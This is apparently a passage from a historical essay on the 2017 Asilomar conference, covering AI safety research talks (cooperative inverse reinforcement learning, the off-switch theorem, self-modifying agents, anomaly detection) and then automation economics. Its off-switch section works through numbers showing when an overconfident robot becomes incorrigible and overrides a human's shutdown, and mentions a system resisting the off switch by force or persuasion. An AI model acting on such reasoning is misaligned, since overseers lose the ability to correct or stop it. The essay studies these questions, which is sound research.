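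Holding the workshop first let specialists question one another in technical language. A logician could explain self-reference without pausing for non-specialists such as an actor or a UN official. It also gave FLI time to condense the talks into one keynote for the larger audience on Friday. Francesca Rossi, who held a grant and sat on the organising committee, liked the research days best. In Conn's *Francesca Rossi Interview* (2017), she said that before the grants it had not been clear that these subjects were open to concrete technical work.

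The main drawback was that many of the people with the most influence over AI missed the details of the projects. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Demis Hassabis do not appear on the workshop programme. A researcher who arrived on Friday doubting that safety was a real technical subject could easily leave without seeing the best evidence that it was. Also, most of the people who examined the projects most closely held grants from the same programme.

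### Value learning

Two of the five talks on value learning started from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions earn the most reward, a number its designers assign to outcomes. If the designers choose the wrong number, the program learns the wrong behaviour. For example, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt may dump it out to collect it again.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what somebody does and looks for the goal that best explains it. For example, if a gardener always takes the long way round a flower bed, the program infers that the gardener doesn't want to crush the flowers.

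This isn't yet enough to make a robot helpful. A robot that adopted the goals of a person fetching coffee would try to get coffee for itself. The basic method also assumes the person does the task as well as possible, but someone teaching a robot might go slowly or repeat a step to make it clear.

Russell's workshop talk, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, described what he and his colleagues call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It is a game in which a human and a robot both try to achieve the human's goal. The human knows the goal and usually acts on it, but the robot has to learn about it from the human. In the best solutions to this game, the robot has a reason to ask questions before acting, and the human has a reason to teach.

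Russell used the off switch to show why the robot's uncertainty matters. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its own off switch because, as he put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that is unsure of the goal can treat a human reaching for the switch as evidence that it is about to do something wrong.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The human knows whether the action is worth +10 or −10.

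| The robot's choice | Action is good (0.6) | Action is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10, as the human allows it | 0, as the human stops it | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Deferring is worth 4 more than the next best choice, so the robot best serves its own objective by leaving its off switch alone. Russell presented the general result as a theorem and compared it to the standard result in decision theory that free information never has negative value.

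The theorem assumes that the robot's only objective is the human's payoff and that the true goal is among those the robot considers possible. It also assumes that the human knows which case holds, chooses accordingly, and is available to choose. Finally, asking must reduce the payoff only slightly. In the example, if waiting for an answer reduced it by more than 4, the robot would do better to act without asking.

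People make mistakes, so suppose instead that the human judges correctly nine times in ten. Deferring then yields 5 on average, which is better than 2. If the human is right only 60% of the time, deferring yields 2, the same as acting alone, and if the human is right less often than that, the robot should ignore them. More generally, with these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting should defer only if the human is right more often than the robot would be by acting.

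This becomes a problem as the robot learns. Suppose it has watched the human for a year and is now 95% sure that the action is good. Acting yields 9 on average, and deferring to the human, who is right nine times in ten, yields 8.5, so the robot goes ahead whatever the human wants. That is fine if the 95% is accurate. But if the robot reached that figure through a mistaken idea of how people behave, its owner can no longer use the off switch to correct the mistake.

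Russell told the workshop about this limit. One of his charts plots the robot's uncertainty against the human's errors and labels three regions as desired, incorrigible and non-functional behaviour. The overconfident robot above is incorrigible. A robot that thinks an action is probably bad and distrusts the human's judgement will switch itself off, which makes it non-functional.

A deeper objection is that people may not have the kind of goal the robot is trying to learn. The example assumes that the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the human. This requires the human to have a utility function, which gives every outcome a consistent score, but people often want one thing one day and the opposite the next. In his notes for Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander worried that an AI that assumed people had utility functions might find one that predicted their behaviour very well but was morally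 monstrous. He thought that working out what people have instead might be an important problem. Russell's own slides describe humans as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent" and heterogeneous, among other things. If the same action is worth +10 to one person and −10 to another, the robot has to decide whom to obey. Russell listed games with several humans as work in progress.

Even so, the idea impressed people at the meeting. According to Slate Star Codex, the technical guests thought uncertainty about rewards was feasible but would require rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up.

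Owain Evans, a researcher at Oxford, had made some progress on human error. People err in systematic ways, such as forgetting things, planning only a few steps ahead and overvaluing whatever comes soonest. As Evans (2017) explained in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people choose the best option apart from random slips. If somebody smokes every week but wishes to quit, it infers that they want to smoke.

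Evans and his collaborators added bias to the program's possible explanations for a person's choices. The program simulates people with different preferences and degrees of short-sightedness, and checks which of them would have made the choices it observed. In simple problems involving procrastination or temptation, the standard method could be arbitrarily wrong about what somebody wanted, while the modified one could recover the person's actual preferences. But the researchers had to tell the program which biases to look for. Someone who smokes a cigarette every week may be content with the habit or regret it, and a program with the wrong list of biases will confuse the two.

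Evans also described a way to stop a program from doing something catastrophic while it learns by trial and error. A person watches the program, blocks any dangerous action before it happens, and gives the program a large penalty. A second program learns from these blocks to recognise dangerous actions, and eventually replaces the person. The unsolved problems were how to keep the person's workload manageable and how to make the second program recognise dangers unlike those it had seen.

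The other three talks were more directly about morality. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) compared two approaches, one of which extends game theory. In their parking game, a driver waiting for a space is blocking a second driver. If the first driver stays put, the payoffs are 3 for the first and 0 for the second. If the first moves aside, the payoffs are 4 and 1 if the second drives past, but 0 and 3 if the second steals the space. A selfish second driver would steal it, so the first stays put, and both end up worse off than if the second could be trusted. A theory of moral choice should explain why a decent second driver would drive past.

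The alternative is to collect people's moral judgements and train a program on them. One question is how wrong it is for a woman to throw a stapler at a colleague who is snoring during her talk. Conitzer and colleagues worried that this approach would at best reproduce people's existing moral standards, although a vote could cancel out individual errors. They also weren't sure what the program should do when people disagree. Seven years later, in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, Conitzer (2024) still found no broadly accepted framework for moral reasoning.

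*Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems* (Rossi, 2017) described a plan to build ethical rules into decisions made by groups of people and machines. Ordinary methods combine individual preferences into one choice. Rossi's team planned to rule out any choice that broke the system's safety constraints or ethical principles, and to include a procedure for settling conflicts between them. The team had published several papers and was working on self-driving cars and on navigation systems that would control cars instead of only advising drivers. Adrian Weller of Cambridge asked whether people could make their moral concepts more precise and consistent.

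### Verification and safe self-modification

The second group of grant holders asked how an AI system could stay safe while it keeps improving itself, as in an intelligence explosion.

Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist in Australia, had a $36,750 grant to work on the problem, according to Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*. In a talk with the same title, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) considered an agent deciding whether to build a more capable successor. The agent seeks a proof that the successor will act safely, but it can't check every action in advance because it can't predict what a better reasoner will do. It can at least design the successor to take only actions that the successor has proved safe.

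The agent must then infer "this action is safe" from "my successor has proved this action safe". If both use the same logical system, this inference relies on the soundness of the agent's own proofs. Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, shows that the agent cannot prove this soundness in general. The theorem states that if a system can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true", it can prove X. A system that could prove that conditional for every X could therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

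Two methods partly got around this problem. In the first, an agent uses a strong system, say number 100, which accepts proofs in system 99, which accepts proofs in system 98, and so on, but each new generation must use a weaker system and the numbers eventually run out. The second, model polymorphism, replaces the fixed number with an unspecified quantity, so that an agent proves an action is safe for an arbitrary number of further steps.

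Kumar and Fallenstein wanted to see whether this worked when a computer checked every detail. They used Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another. In their agent, a complicated, untrusted program suggests a command, with a proof that the command is no worse than a safe default. A short, trusted program checks the proof. If the proof holds, the agent carries out the command. Otherwise, it uses the default.

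By January 2017 they had a formal description of Botworld, the two-part design and part of a proof that the design was correct, but had not built a self-improving agent. One looked possible, but Kumar and Fallenstein estimated that it would take about four person-years, on top of more than 25 for the tools it relied on, which a grant of $36,750 could not pay for. In Creighton's *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (2019), Kumar called the project a massive undertaking that had at least built much of the necessary infrastructure. He suggested that another of MIRI's ideas, logical induction, might also solve the problem.

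Andrew Critch of MIRI and Berkeley had presented logical induction in the same session. Ordinary probability theory describes how a reasoner should respond to new observations, but it assumes that the reasoner instantly sees every consequence of what it already knows, whereas real reasoners need time. In *Recent Work on Agent Foundations for Robust and Beneficial AI*, Critch (2017) gave the example of the tenth digit of the square root of 10. Without any new observations, someone might give a 10% chance that it is 7 after a minute's thought and 1% after a day's, and would give 0 with unlimited time.

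Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI had found a criterion for how such estimates should change as a reasoner calculates, and an algorithm that provably meets it. A reasoner that meets the criterion can trust its own future judgements without running into paradox. Critch had not expected a solution for at least a decade. He had also adapted Löb's theorem to agents with limited memory and speed, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016). Logical induction had the most complete result of the projects in this group, but it was a mathematical foundation and didn't give engineers a way to check a neural network.

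Bas Steunebrink, from the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, thought proving a change safe in advance was the wrong approach. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Steunebrink, 2017) proposed that an AI system should change itself only in small steps, adding to what it has without overwriting it. The system would treat each change as provisional, rate it over time and undo it if it worked badly. People would teach the system from "baby beginnings" and keep testing whether it understood which chains of events would break an ethical rule.

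Steunebrink used the talk to criticise FLI's draft principles. One required an AI system that modified its own algorithms to keep the full new system verifiably safe, which he called "wrong and unsafe". A newer draft asked for strict safety and control measures, but he thought it still did nothing to make the system understand its constraints. His own method would have trouble with a change that causes no harm for months and then does irreversible damage. He accepted that the teaching had to be complete before the system could stop somebody, by force or by persuasion, from pressing the off switch.

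Bart Selman studied how the limits of computation affect self-improvement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Bart Selman*, his project used complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem takes as it gets larger, to estimate whether and how fast AI could pass human level in different kinds of thinking. If a task becomes exponentially harder as it grows, a machine with a thousand times the computing power may do only slightly better at it. Stefano Ermon of Stanford also spoke. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* lists his earlier talk on guaranteeing the accuracy of estimates in complicated probabilistic models.

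The speakers then debated recursive self-improvement with Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher sceptical of runaway progress. The panel's title listed "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff", where takeoff means the rise from human-level AI to something far beyond it. Conn's page links to slides for most of the workshop talks but to nothing from the panels, so the public record doesn't show who took which side. Among the speakers' projects, Steunebrink's method requires progress slow enough for people to teach and test the system, while Kumar's and Critch's work would matter most if progress were too fast for that. Selman was trying to find out which was more likely.

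### Control and uncertainty

The third group, which met on Thursday morning, worked on what happens when machine learning systems, which usually do well on data like their training data, are given different data. *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning* (Liang, Steinhardt and Khani, 2017) explained why a low average error rate isn't enough. A system that is wrong in 1% of cases sounds safe if those cases come up at random, but a system searching for the highest possible score may reach exactly those cases, and an attacker will look for them.

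The project with the most thorough experiments came from Oregon State University. In *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, Fern, Dietterich and colleagues (2017) wanted a classifier to detect examples that belong to none of the categories it was trained on. They first tried conformal prediction, an existing method that gives a set of possible labels instead of one. The method holds back some of the training data, measures how unusual each held-back example is for its correct label, and uses these scores to set a cut-off for each label. For a new example, it keeps every label for which the example's score is no higher than that label's cut-off. If new data resemble the old, the set will contain the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

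When an example belongs to none of the known categories, the set should be empty. The team trained a neural network on pictures of cats, dogs, fictional animals and string beans, and showed it mushrooms. They also hid some categories from a simpler type of classifier and tested it on handwritten digits, among other data. In the digit test, the sets were empty only some of the time. The team concluded that standard conformal prediction could not reliably detect unknown categories.

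They therefore planned to run an anomaly detector, a program that flags unusual data, ahead of the classifier. To choose one, they compared eight detectors on 25,685 test datasets, which varied in how rare, well hidden and tightly clustered the anomalies were, and in how much irrelevant information surrounded them. A method called isolation forest performed slightly better than the others. It repeatedly splits the data at random and flags the points that end up alone after only a few splits. Methods that draw a boundary around the normal data did surprisingly badly.

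This was useful engineering, but Fern and colleagues acknowledged that it was incomplete. They asked the workshop what a system should do once the alarm goes off. Stopping a self-driving car at speed, for example, may be as dangerous as letting it carry on. They also asked how anyone could prove that the whole arrangement was safe. Thomas Dietterich's AAAI presidential address, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), discussed robustness to "unknown unknowns", and in August 2026 his home page still listed anomaly detection among his research, with FLI as one of the funders.

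One of Liang and colleagues' two other ideas was to let a model answer "don't know". Many models may fit the training data perfectly but disagree about a new question. Checking them all would be slow, so the method picks two at random and answers only when they agree. The team tested this on questions about geography, such as the population of Texas. The method works only if some model of the chosen type makes no errors, which is rarely true outside simple tasks.

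The other idea was to estimate how often a model is wrong without knowing the right answers. Suppose the model makes its judgement from three separate sources, such as a video's pictures, soundtrack and caption. The more often they agree, the more accurate the model probably is. Steinhardt and Liang, in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, showed that this can work even on data very different from the training data. The sources must be independent of one another once the right answer is fixed. If something misleads all three in the same way, they will agree on a wrong answer and the model will seem more accurate than it is. Liang ended his talk by asking whether anyone could weaken the assumptions.

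Fuxin Li wanted a system never to extrapolate to unfamiliar data, and to test first whether an input was normal or the work of an attacker. Brian Ziebart wanted the system to make a prediction about unfamiliar data, but to base it on the worst case consistent with the data it already had. Manuela Veloso and Long Ouyang also presented projects in this group.

In *Scalable AI control*, Paul Christiano (2017), a researcher at OpenAI, proposed to take whatever type of AI turned out to work and produce an aligned version, one that does what people want and is almost as fast and capable as the original. If the aligned version were much slower or weaker, developers would have a reason to skimp on safety, and unsafe systems would spread.

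Christiano's method for reinforcement learning starts with a human expert training a weak agent. The expert and the agent then work together, more slowly but making better decisions than the agent can alone. Those decisions are used to train a stronger agent, and the process repeats. The hope is that a person can supervise an agent more capable than any person, because each agent helps to train the next. Christiano had no experimental results to report. He listed the conditions the method still had to meet, above all that the human and agent together must always outperform the agent alone while keeping to the human's aims. A small flaw at one stage could pass to every later one.

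Learning goals from people's feedback became the most widely used of the workshop's ideas. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) made it the basis of a research programme, citing Christiano among many others, and developers later used human feedback routinely to train chatbots. Russell's robot accepted the off switch because it was uncertain about what people wanted. Developers don't usually build this uncertainty into chatbots, which they usually train to score well on a reward learned from people's ratings.

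### What could go wrong

The control talks were followed by the "red-team" panel, named after the practice of asking a group to attack a plan to find its weaknesses. Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Eric Drexler, Jan Leike, Percy Liang and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed what could go wrong with AGI and how to avoid it. The public record includes the panel's title and members but not their arguments. Two of the panellists had recently given relevant talks. Liang had just explained to the same audience how a powerful system might seek out its own rare errors. Yudkowsky had spoken at Stanford in 2016 about open technical problems in alignment, in a talk that MIRI's *AI Alignment* summarises.

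All five panellists took the risks seriously, so the panel was well suited to finding flaws in safety proposals but less suited to testing whether AGI was a serious danger. FLI could have added a sceptic such as LeCun or Ng by bringing one in about a day early. It left that argument to the main conference, where Saturday's research-agenda panel also returned to the question of what to work on.

### Training researchers and predicting progress

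Late on Thursday the workshop discussed the field's shortage of people. Anna Salamon, of the Center for Applied Rationality, and Christiano reported on educational projects and then discussed how to teach and mentor AI safety researchers, with Critch as moderator. Such work had been a small part of FLI's programme. According to Krakovna's slides for *AI Risk Why and How*, 32 of the 37 grants went to research projects, four to outreach and one to a research centre. But several speakers had described problems that needed more specialists than they had. Kumar, for example, needed four person-years of work from people who could use theorem-proving software.

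Owen Cotton-Barratt, of the Global Priorities Project, gave the last grant talk. Jaan Tallinn then chaired a discussion of prediction with Cotton-Barratt, Allan Dafoe and Anthony Aguirre. The choice between the projects of the previous two days depends partly on when one expects human-level AI. Someone who expected it within ten years would have good reason to fund work on the learning systems that companies were already building, while someone who expected it in fifty could wait for Critch's mathematics.

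### The keynotes on Friday

Viktoriya Krakovna summarised the workshop for the wider audience in her keynote on the first morning of the main conference, *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* (Krakovna, 2017). She gave 16 speakers a sentence or two each, under four headings: value learning, robust self-modification, anomaly detection, and governance and policy. She moved Christiano from control to value learning, which suited his project better, and left out Selman, Ermon and Critch.

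Krakovna's slides mostly describe each researcher's aims and rarely their findings. Guests learned, for example, that Dietterich used one algorithm to detect when another was extrapolating, but not that the standard method had failed his test. The slides showed little of the progress made since 2015, but were better evidence that the field now existed, with research teams in universities, companies and independent institutes. Krakovna encouraged the guests to talk to the grant holders.

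Russell followed with a longer argument in his keynote, *Provably Beneficial AI*. He started from the premise that AI systems will eventually make better decisions than people. He warned of a system extremely good at achieving something other than what people want, and reminded the audience of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Whatever its main goal, such a system would do better by staying switched on and acquiring resources.

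Russell then went through reasons people give for ignoring the problem. To those who thought it was too soon to worry, he replied by asking when people ought to start worrying if an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 2066. Others had compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell thought it was more like spending billions on moving humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe. These replies work against someone who accepts that very capable AI is coming and wants to deal with it later, but they do little to persuade someone who thinks it isn't coming, since astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and nobody could do the same for AI.

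He proposed changing what AI researchers aim for. He wanted safety to be part of what it means to build AI, just as a civil engineer says "I design bridges" without adding that they don't fall down. Researchers would define a precise problem for the robot to solve, prove that a person is better off with a robot that solves it, and then gradually make the assumptions more realistic. He was encouraged by the huge amount of evidence about human behaviour available to learn from, and by commercial pressure, since a household robot that cooked the family's cat for dinner would be bad for business long before anyone built a superintelligence. He suggested personal assistants and smart homes to researchers who found AGI too remote to work on.

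The keynote also covered the cooperative game and the off-switch theorem, but its slides omit the workshop chart showing when a robot would stop obeying a fallible human. The slides include human irrationality and inconsistency as a reason for researchers to work hard, but don't connect this to the theorem.

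## The first day: economics and work

Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT gave Friday's first keynote, on jobs and incomes, before Krakovna and Russell spoke. After lunch and the breakout groups, the whole conference spent three hours on the same subject.

Work was a good first subject because guests who disagreed about superintelligence could still discuss, for example, what truck drivers will do when trucks drive themselves. Andrew Ng, whose comparison with overpopulation on Mars Russell answered that morning, could speak about automation from experience. Guests who expected superintelligence could treat lost jobs as an early, milder case of machines overtaking people. Economists also had decades of data to draw on, while there was none on superintelligent machines.

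Yoshua Bengio mentioned the economists' day first when Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, asked him about the highlights. He especially liked Jeffrey Sachs's talk, and thought the automation figures gave a hint of what could happen later. He confirmed that he had thought less about AI safety before the conference. He also linked AI safety to economics, arguing that people are more likely to misuse AI in a violent and unequal society.

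AI researchers could do little about the problem. Russell could ask his audience to build different machines, but governments set taxes and run schools, and the guest list included only two serving officials.

### The afternoon's programme

Daniela Rus, a roboticist who directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, gave the first talk. She then joined Ng, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google and Moshe Vardi of Rice University on a panel about how AI was "automating and augmenting work". A machine automates work by doing a task in place of a person, and augments it by making the person more productive. The same translation software may do both, replacing one translator and letting another handle twice as much text.

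Talks by economists came next. Conn's programme leaves the list of them blank, but other sources identify at least two of the speakers. *The Latest on Tech, Jobs, and Wages from Andrew McAfee* (2017), by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, summarises a talk that McAfee, the initiative's co-director, gave at the conference. Jeffrey Sachs, an economist at Columbia, lists a recording of his talk on his website. Both then sat on a panel with Eric Schmidt, chairman of Google's parent company, and Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn. The afternoon ended with a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about what makes people happy.

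There was little time for questions. Scott Alexander wanted to challenge a panel about retraining, but by the time he had looked up a statistic for his question, the panel had moved on.

### Why people might not go the way of horses

Brynjolfsson's keynote started with the economist Wassily Leontief's prediction that machines would replace human workers as they had replaced horses. *AI and the Economy* (Brynjolfsson, 2017), his slides for the talk, gave five reasons to doubt it. After centuries of such predictions, the world had more jobs than ever. Cheaper production lowers prices, so people buy more, and making more takes more workers. Human wants have no obvious limit. Some jobs seem to need people, and the United States had more bank tellers in 2009 than in 1999. Finally, people, unlike horses, can revolt and change the rules.

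Another economist at the conference gave an example that weakens the argument from history. According to Slate Star Codex, the number of horses rose after the stirrup made them more useful, and rose again after the railway took over their long journeys, but fell after the car arrived. An observer in 1890 could have cited the whole history of transport as evidence that horses would not be replaced. AI may similarly reduce the demand for human workers, even if past machines did not.

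Brynjolfsson accepted that technology makes the economy bigger, but said there was "no economic law that everyone, or even most people, will benefit". He said the gains may go to skilled workers over unskilled ones, to owners of capital over workers, or to a few superstars over everyone else. Vardi, interviewed later by Davey (2017) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, gave an example of how few workers a superstar company may need. In 1990 Detroit's three largest companies were worth $65 billion and employed 1.2 million people. In 2016 Silicon Valley's three largest were worth $1.5 trillion and employed 190,000. That is about $54,000 of company value per worker in Detroit and nearly $8 million in Silicon Valley.

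Brynjolfsson called himself a "mindful optimist", according to MIT IDE's *Erik Brynjolfsson* (2017). He thought technology could make most people better off, but only if skills, organisations and institutions caught up with it.

Brynjolfsson had said much of this in Puerto Rico, where his slides, *AI and Economics* (2015), already contained the warning about economic law and the three sets of winners and losers. By 2017 more economists had taken up the subject, and he headed one slide "From Lonely Voices to a Growing Chorus". He quoted Angus Deaton, a Nobel laureate, who thought robots a far greater threat than globalisation, and Larry Katz, who said that automation had mattered much more in the long run. The White House had published two reports on AI, and the American Economic Association was holding a session on it at the same time as the Asilomar meeting. This was good evidence of interest,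 but several of the items were only plans or workshops.

### What robots had done to jobs

The most concrete new evidence was a study of industrial robots by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Brynjolfsson quoted it, and Alexander heard several economists refer to it. The study compared American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. Zones more exposed to robots after 1990 lost jobs and wages relative to the others, although they had followed similar trends before 1990. This effect was distinct from the effect of imports from China. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each additional robot reduced employment by about seven workers, and one more robot per thousand workers reduced wages by 1.2% to 1.6%.

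In the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020, Acemoglu and Restrepo published smaller estimates: one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If six people in ten have jobs, a thousand workers correspond to about 1,670 people, so each robot reduced employment by about 3.3 jobs. The effect on jobs was about half the estimate that circulated at Asilomar, and the effect on wages was about a third of the estimate or less. The robots were mostly factory machines, and the study could not show whether software that reads contracts would have the same effect.

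Alexander left thinking that most of the economists there considered technological unemployment real, important and already happening. He suspected that economists who attend AI conferences were a biased sample, so he checked a regular poll of leading economists. To his surprise, those polled were uncertain but leaned the same way.

The slides are more cautious than his summary. McAfee asked in his why there was no mass unemployment. Brynjolfsson wrote soon afterwards that the challenge was rapidly changing work rather than the end of work.

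### The loss of middle-class jobs

McAfee discussed the "hollowing out" of the workforce, in which jobs in the middle of the pay scale disappear while jobs at the top and bottom grow. In his slides, *A FAQ on tech, jobs, and wages* (2017), he blamed the automation of routine work. Bookkeeping and repetitive factory work follow precise rules, which makes them easy to computerise. Designing a building and helping an elderly person get dressed are both harder to reduce to rules, though the second job pays much less.

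McAfee argued that this could happen without mass unemployment because the economy was growing and displaced workers moved to other jobs, often worse ones. Vardi told Davey that many factory jobs paid $25 an hour with benefits, and that people who lost them often ended up in service jobs at $12 without benefits. Over a 2,000-hour year, their pay falls from $50,000 to $24,000, but they still count as employed. Others had stopped working altogether. Vardi said that one in five working-class men aged 25 to 54 without a college education had no job.

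McAfee flatly denied that globalisation or China was the main cause. He showed that American factories had kept increasing output while employing fewer people, and quoted research by the economists David Autor and David Dorn that tested offshoring and immigration as explanations and found neither central. But rising output doesn't rule out Chinese competition. Imports could close a furniture factory with a thousand workers while a chip factory with a hundred expanded, so that total output rose as jobs disappeared. Sachs writes in *Smart machines and the future of jobs* that trade and offshoring probably contributed to the widening pay gap alongside technology.

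McAfee also showed charts of mortality and social decay in the United States, but wrote that the consequences of lost jobs were hard to state precisely. He closed by warning that if current trends continued, "the people will rise up before the machines do". The conference would discuss superintelligence the next day, and his warning gave even those who doubted that machines would ever take over a reason to worry.

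### How better machines could make people poorer

In the slides for his talk, *Robotics, AI, and the Macro-Economy*, Sachs (2017) estimated that manual work had fallen from about 70% of the American workforce in 1900 to about 10%. On any given day, 42% of adults worked, for an average of 7 hours 34 minutes, or 3 hours 10 minutes across the whole adult population. Sachs thought that last figure had probably fallen by more than half. He regarded these changes as major gains, although they had come with unemployment among low-skilled workers, inequality and obesity.

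Sachs roughly estimated that labour's share of income had fallen from about 50% to about 30%. His estimate is lower than the usual figure because he counted the return on education, which includes most of a surgeon's salary, separately as human capital. So far, educated workers had gained some of what unskilled workers lost. Sachs thought it realistic that by 2050 income would shift decisively away from both groups and towards the owners of machines.

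He and several co-authors had studied how this could leave people worse off. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, modelled machines that replace young, unskilled workers. Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda, in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, found that an improvement in robots can reduce total output after a generation. It happens in four steps:

1. Robots improve, so investors put more money into them and less into ordinary machines that need workers.
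2. With fewer machines to work with, each worker produces less, and wages fall.
3. Young people save out of their wages, so they now save less.
4. The next generation therefore has less capital of every kind, and the economy may produce less than it did before the robots improved.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. People work when young, save half their wages, and live on the return when old. The investment lasts one generation. Workers' output is 12 times the square root of the amount invested in ordinary machines, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. Robots need no workers. At first they produce 2 for every 1 invested, no better than ordinary machines, so nobody buys them. Then they improve and produce 3.

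| | Before | When robots improve | One generation later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested in ordinary machines | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Invested in robots | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Output of workers | 36 | 24 | 24 |
| Output of robots | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Total output | 36 | 39 | 30 |
| Wages of the young | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Income of the old, who own the machines | 18 | 27 | 18 |

When robots improve, the income of the old rises from 18 to 27, but the young earn 12 instead of 18 and save 6 instead of 9. By the time these young people are old, total output has fallen to 30. Every later generation has less to spend when young than people had before the improvement, and no more when old.

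Redistribution can prevent this. Suppose the government takes 6 from the old in each generation and gives it to the young. The young again have 18 and save 9, so output stays at 39. The old keep 21, more than their original 18. Everyone can gain from better robots if the young have enough to save.

Whether robots leave people worse off depends on the model's assumptions. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) found harm more likely when people save little and when ordinary machines matter more to workers' productivity. In some versions of its model, small improvements in robots do harm but large ones eventually make people better off. *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, used a related model and concluded that machines could leave everyone worse off in the long run. But The Journalist's Resource notes that with a high national saving rate, workers in that model ended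 up with nearly their original wages and could buy 20% more with them. Brynjolfsson's keynote quoted only the bleak conclusion, that without redistribution smart machines "can mean long-term misery for all".

At Asilomar, Sachs presented a different outcome, in which owners of capital earn more and leave more to their children, while the children of poor and working-class families lose most. In *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times*, he argues that robots can make richer households better off and poorer ones worse off at the same time. This makes redistribution harder to achieve, because the rich have a reason to accept the tax only if their own descendants also stand to lose.

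### What to do about it

The economists agreed much more about the problem than about the remedy. McAfee's slides said that what to do depended on whom you talked to, and included a diagram of nine remedies proposed by economists, technologists and politicians, ranging from a basic income to a trade war. His own suggestions, according to MIT's summary, were education reform, less regulation and a larger earned income tax credit, which tops up the wages of low-paid Americans. Brynjolfsson presented an open-ended list of 17 policy areas, including wealth taxes, competition law and wider ownership of robots.

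Sachs had a more definite plan, which was to tax the owners of capital and spend the money on free training for the young and tax credits for low-wage workers. The tax credits fit his model well, since they give money directly to young workers. Free training fits less well with his forecast for 2050, because if machines also reduce the value of human capital, a degree may be a poor investment even when it is free. At a March seminar described in MIT IDE's *Redefining Work, Income in the AI Economy* (2017), Sachs complained of too much "fixation" with jobs. He preferred to welcome automation and share the income, and pointed to Norway and Sweden, which combine advanced technology with long paid holidays.

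Many guests were more interested in retraining. Alexander was astonished to hear top economists enthusiastically propose teaching unemployed truck drivers in West Virginia to code. He had thought the idea was a caricature. He admitted that a programme in Kentucky had turned some coal miners into web developers, and he couldn't think of a good reason former miners would be less able to learn than anyone else. But between 30% and 50% of children fail high-school algebra, and he wanted to know how they would learn computer science.

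His statistic suggests that retraining will not help everybody, but it doesn't show that retraining fails, since some of those children could learn later and some displaced workers passed algebra easily. The success in Kentucky is weak evidence about the average driver, because people who volunteer for a programming course are probably better suited to it than those who don't. Davey reports that 15 million American jobs involve operating a vehicle, and Vardi wanted training to be accessible before those jobs disappeared.

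McAfee had been more confident about the remedy in 2015. He appeared in the Puerto Rico session with James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, and a panel made up mainly of economists followed. In *A Wicked Flip?*, he recommended an "Econ 101 playbook" of education, infrastructure, entrepreneurship, immigration and original research, and said the playbook was clear but nobody was following it. Two years later, two months after Donald Trump's election, he presented immigration as one disputed option among nine.

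The evidence had also changed since 2015, when Osborne presented *The Future of Employment*, his work with Carl Benedikt Frey on which jobs computers might take over. Their well-known forecast put 47% of American workers in occupations at high risk of automation within a decade or two. By 2017 the speakers could cite a measured effect of machines already in use, which was a better basis for policy even though the estimate later shrank. The 2017 session also gave AI companies more of a say than the 2015 one, where Scott Phoenix was the only AI entrepreneur.

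The eventual principle on shared prosperity says that AI's economic gains should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity. It doesn't specify a tax, credit or training scheme, so supporters of wealth taxes and supporters of deregulation could both easily sign it.

### Income and purpose

The session's title was about how to avoid leaving people without "income or purpose", and most of the economists' material was about income. The conversation with Kahneman came closest to addressing purpose. He explained a related doubt about economic growth when Brynjolfsson interviewed him the following year. In the extract in Marginal Revolution's *Erik Brynjolfsson interviews Daniel Kahneman* (2018), he says it is "not at all obvious" that people are happier than they used to be, because they adapt to most of what they have.

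If he was right, making everyone richer might do less for happiness than the economists hoped. By the same reasoning, people might get used to having less work, especially if they kept their incomes, as Sachs wanted. McAfee's charts, however, raised the possibility that communities that lose their jobs go on suffering for years. But those workers had lost pay as well as purpose, so their experience doesn't establish how people would live with a good income and no job.

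### The figures since then

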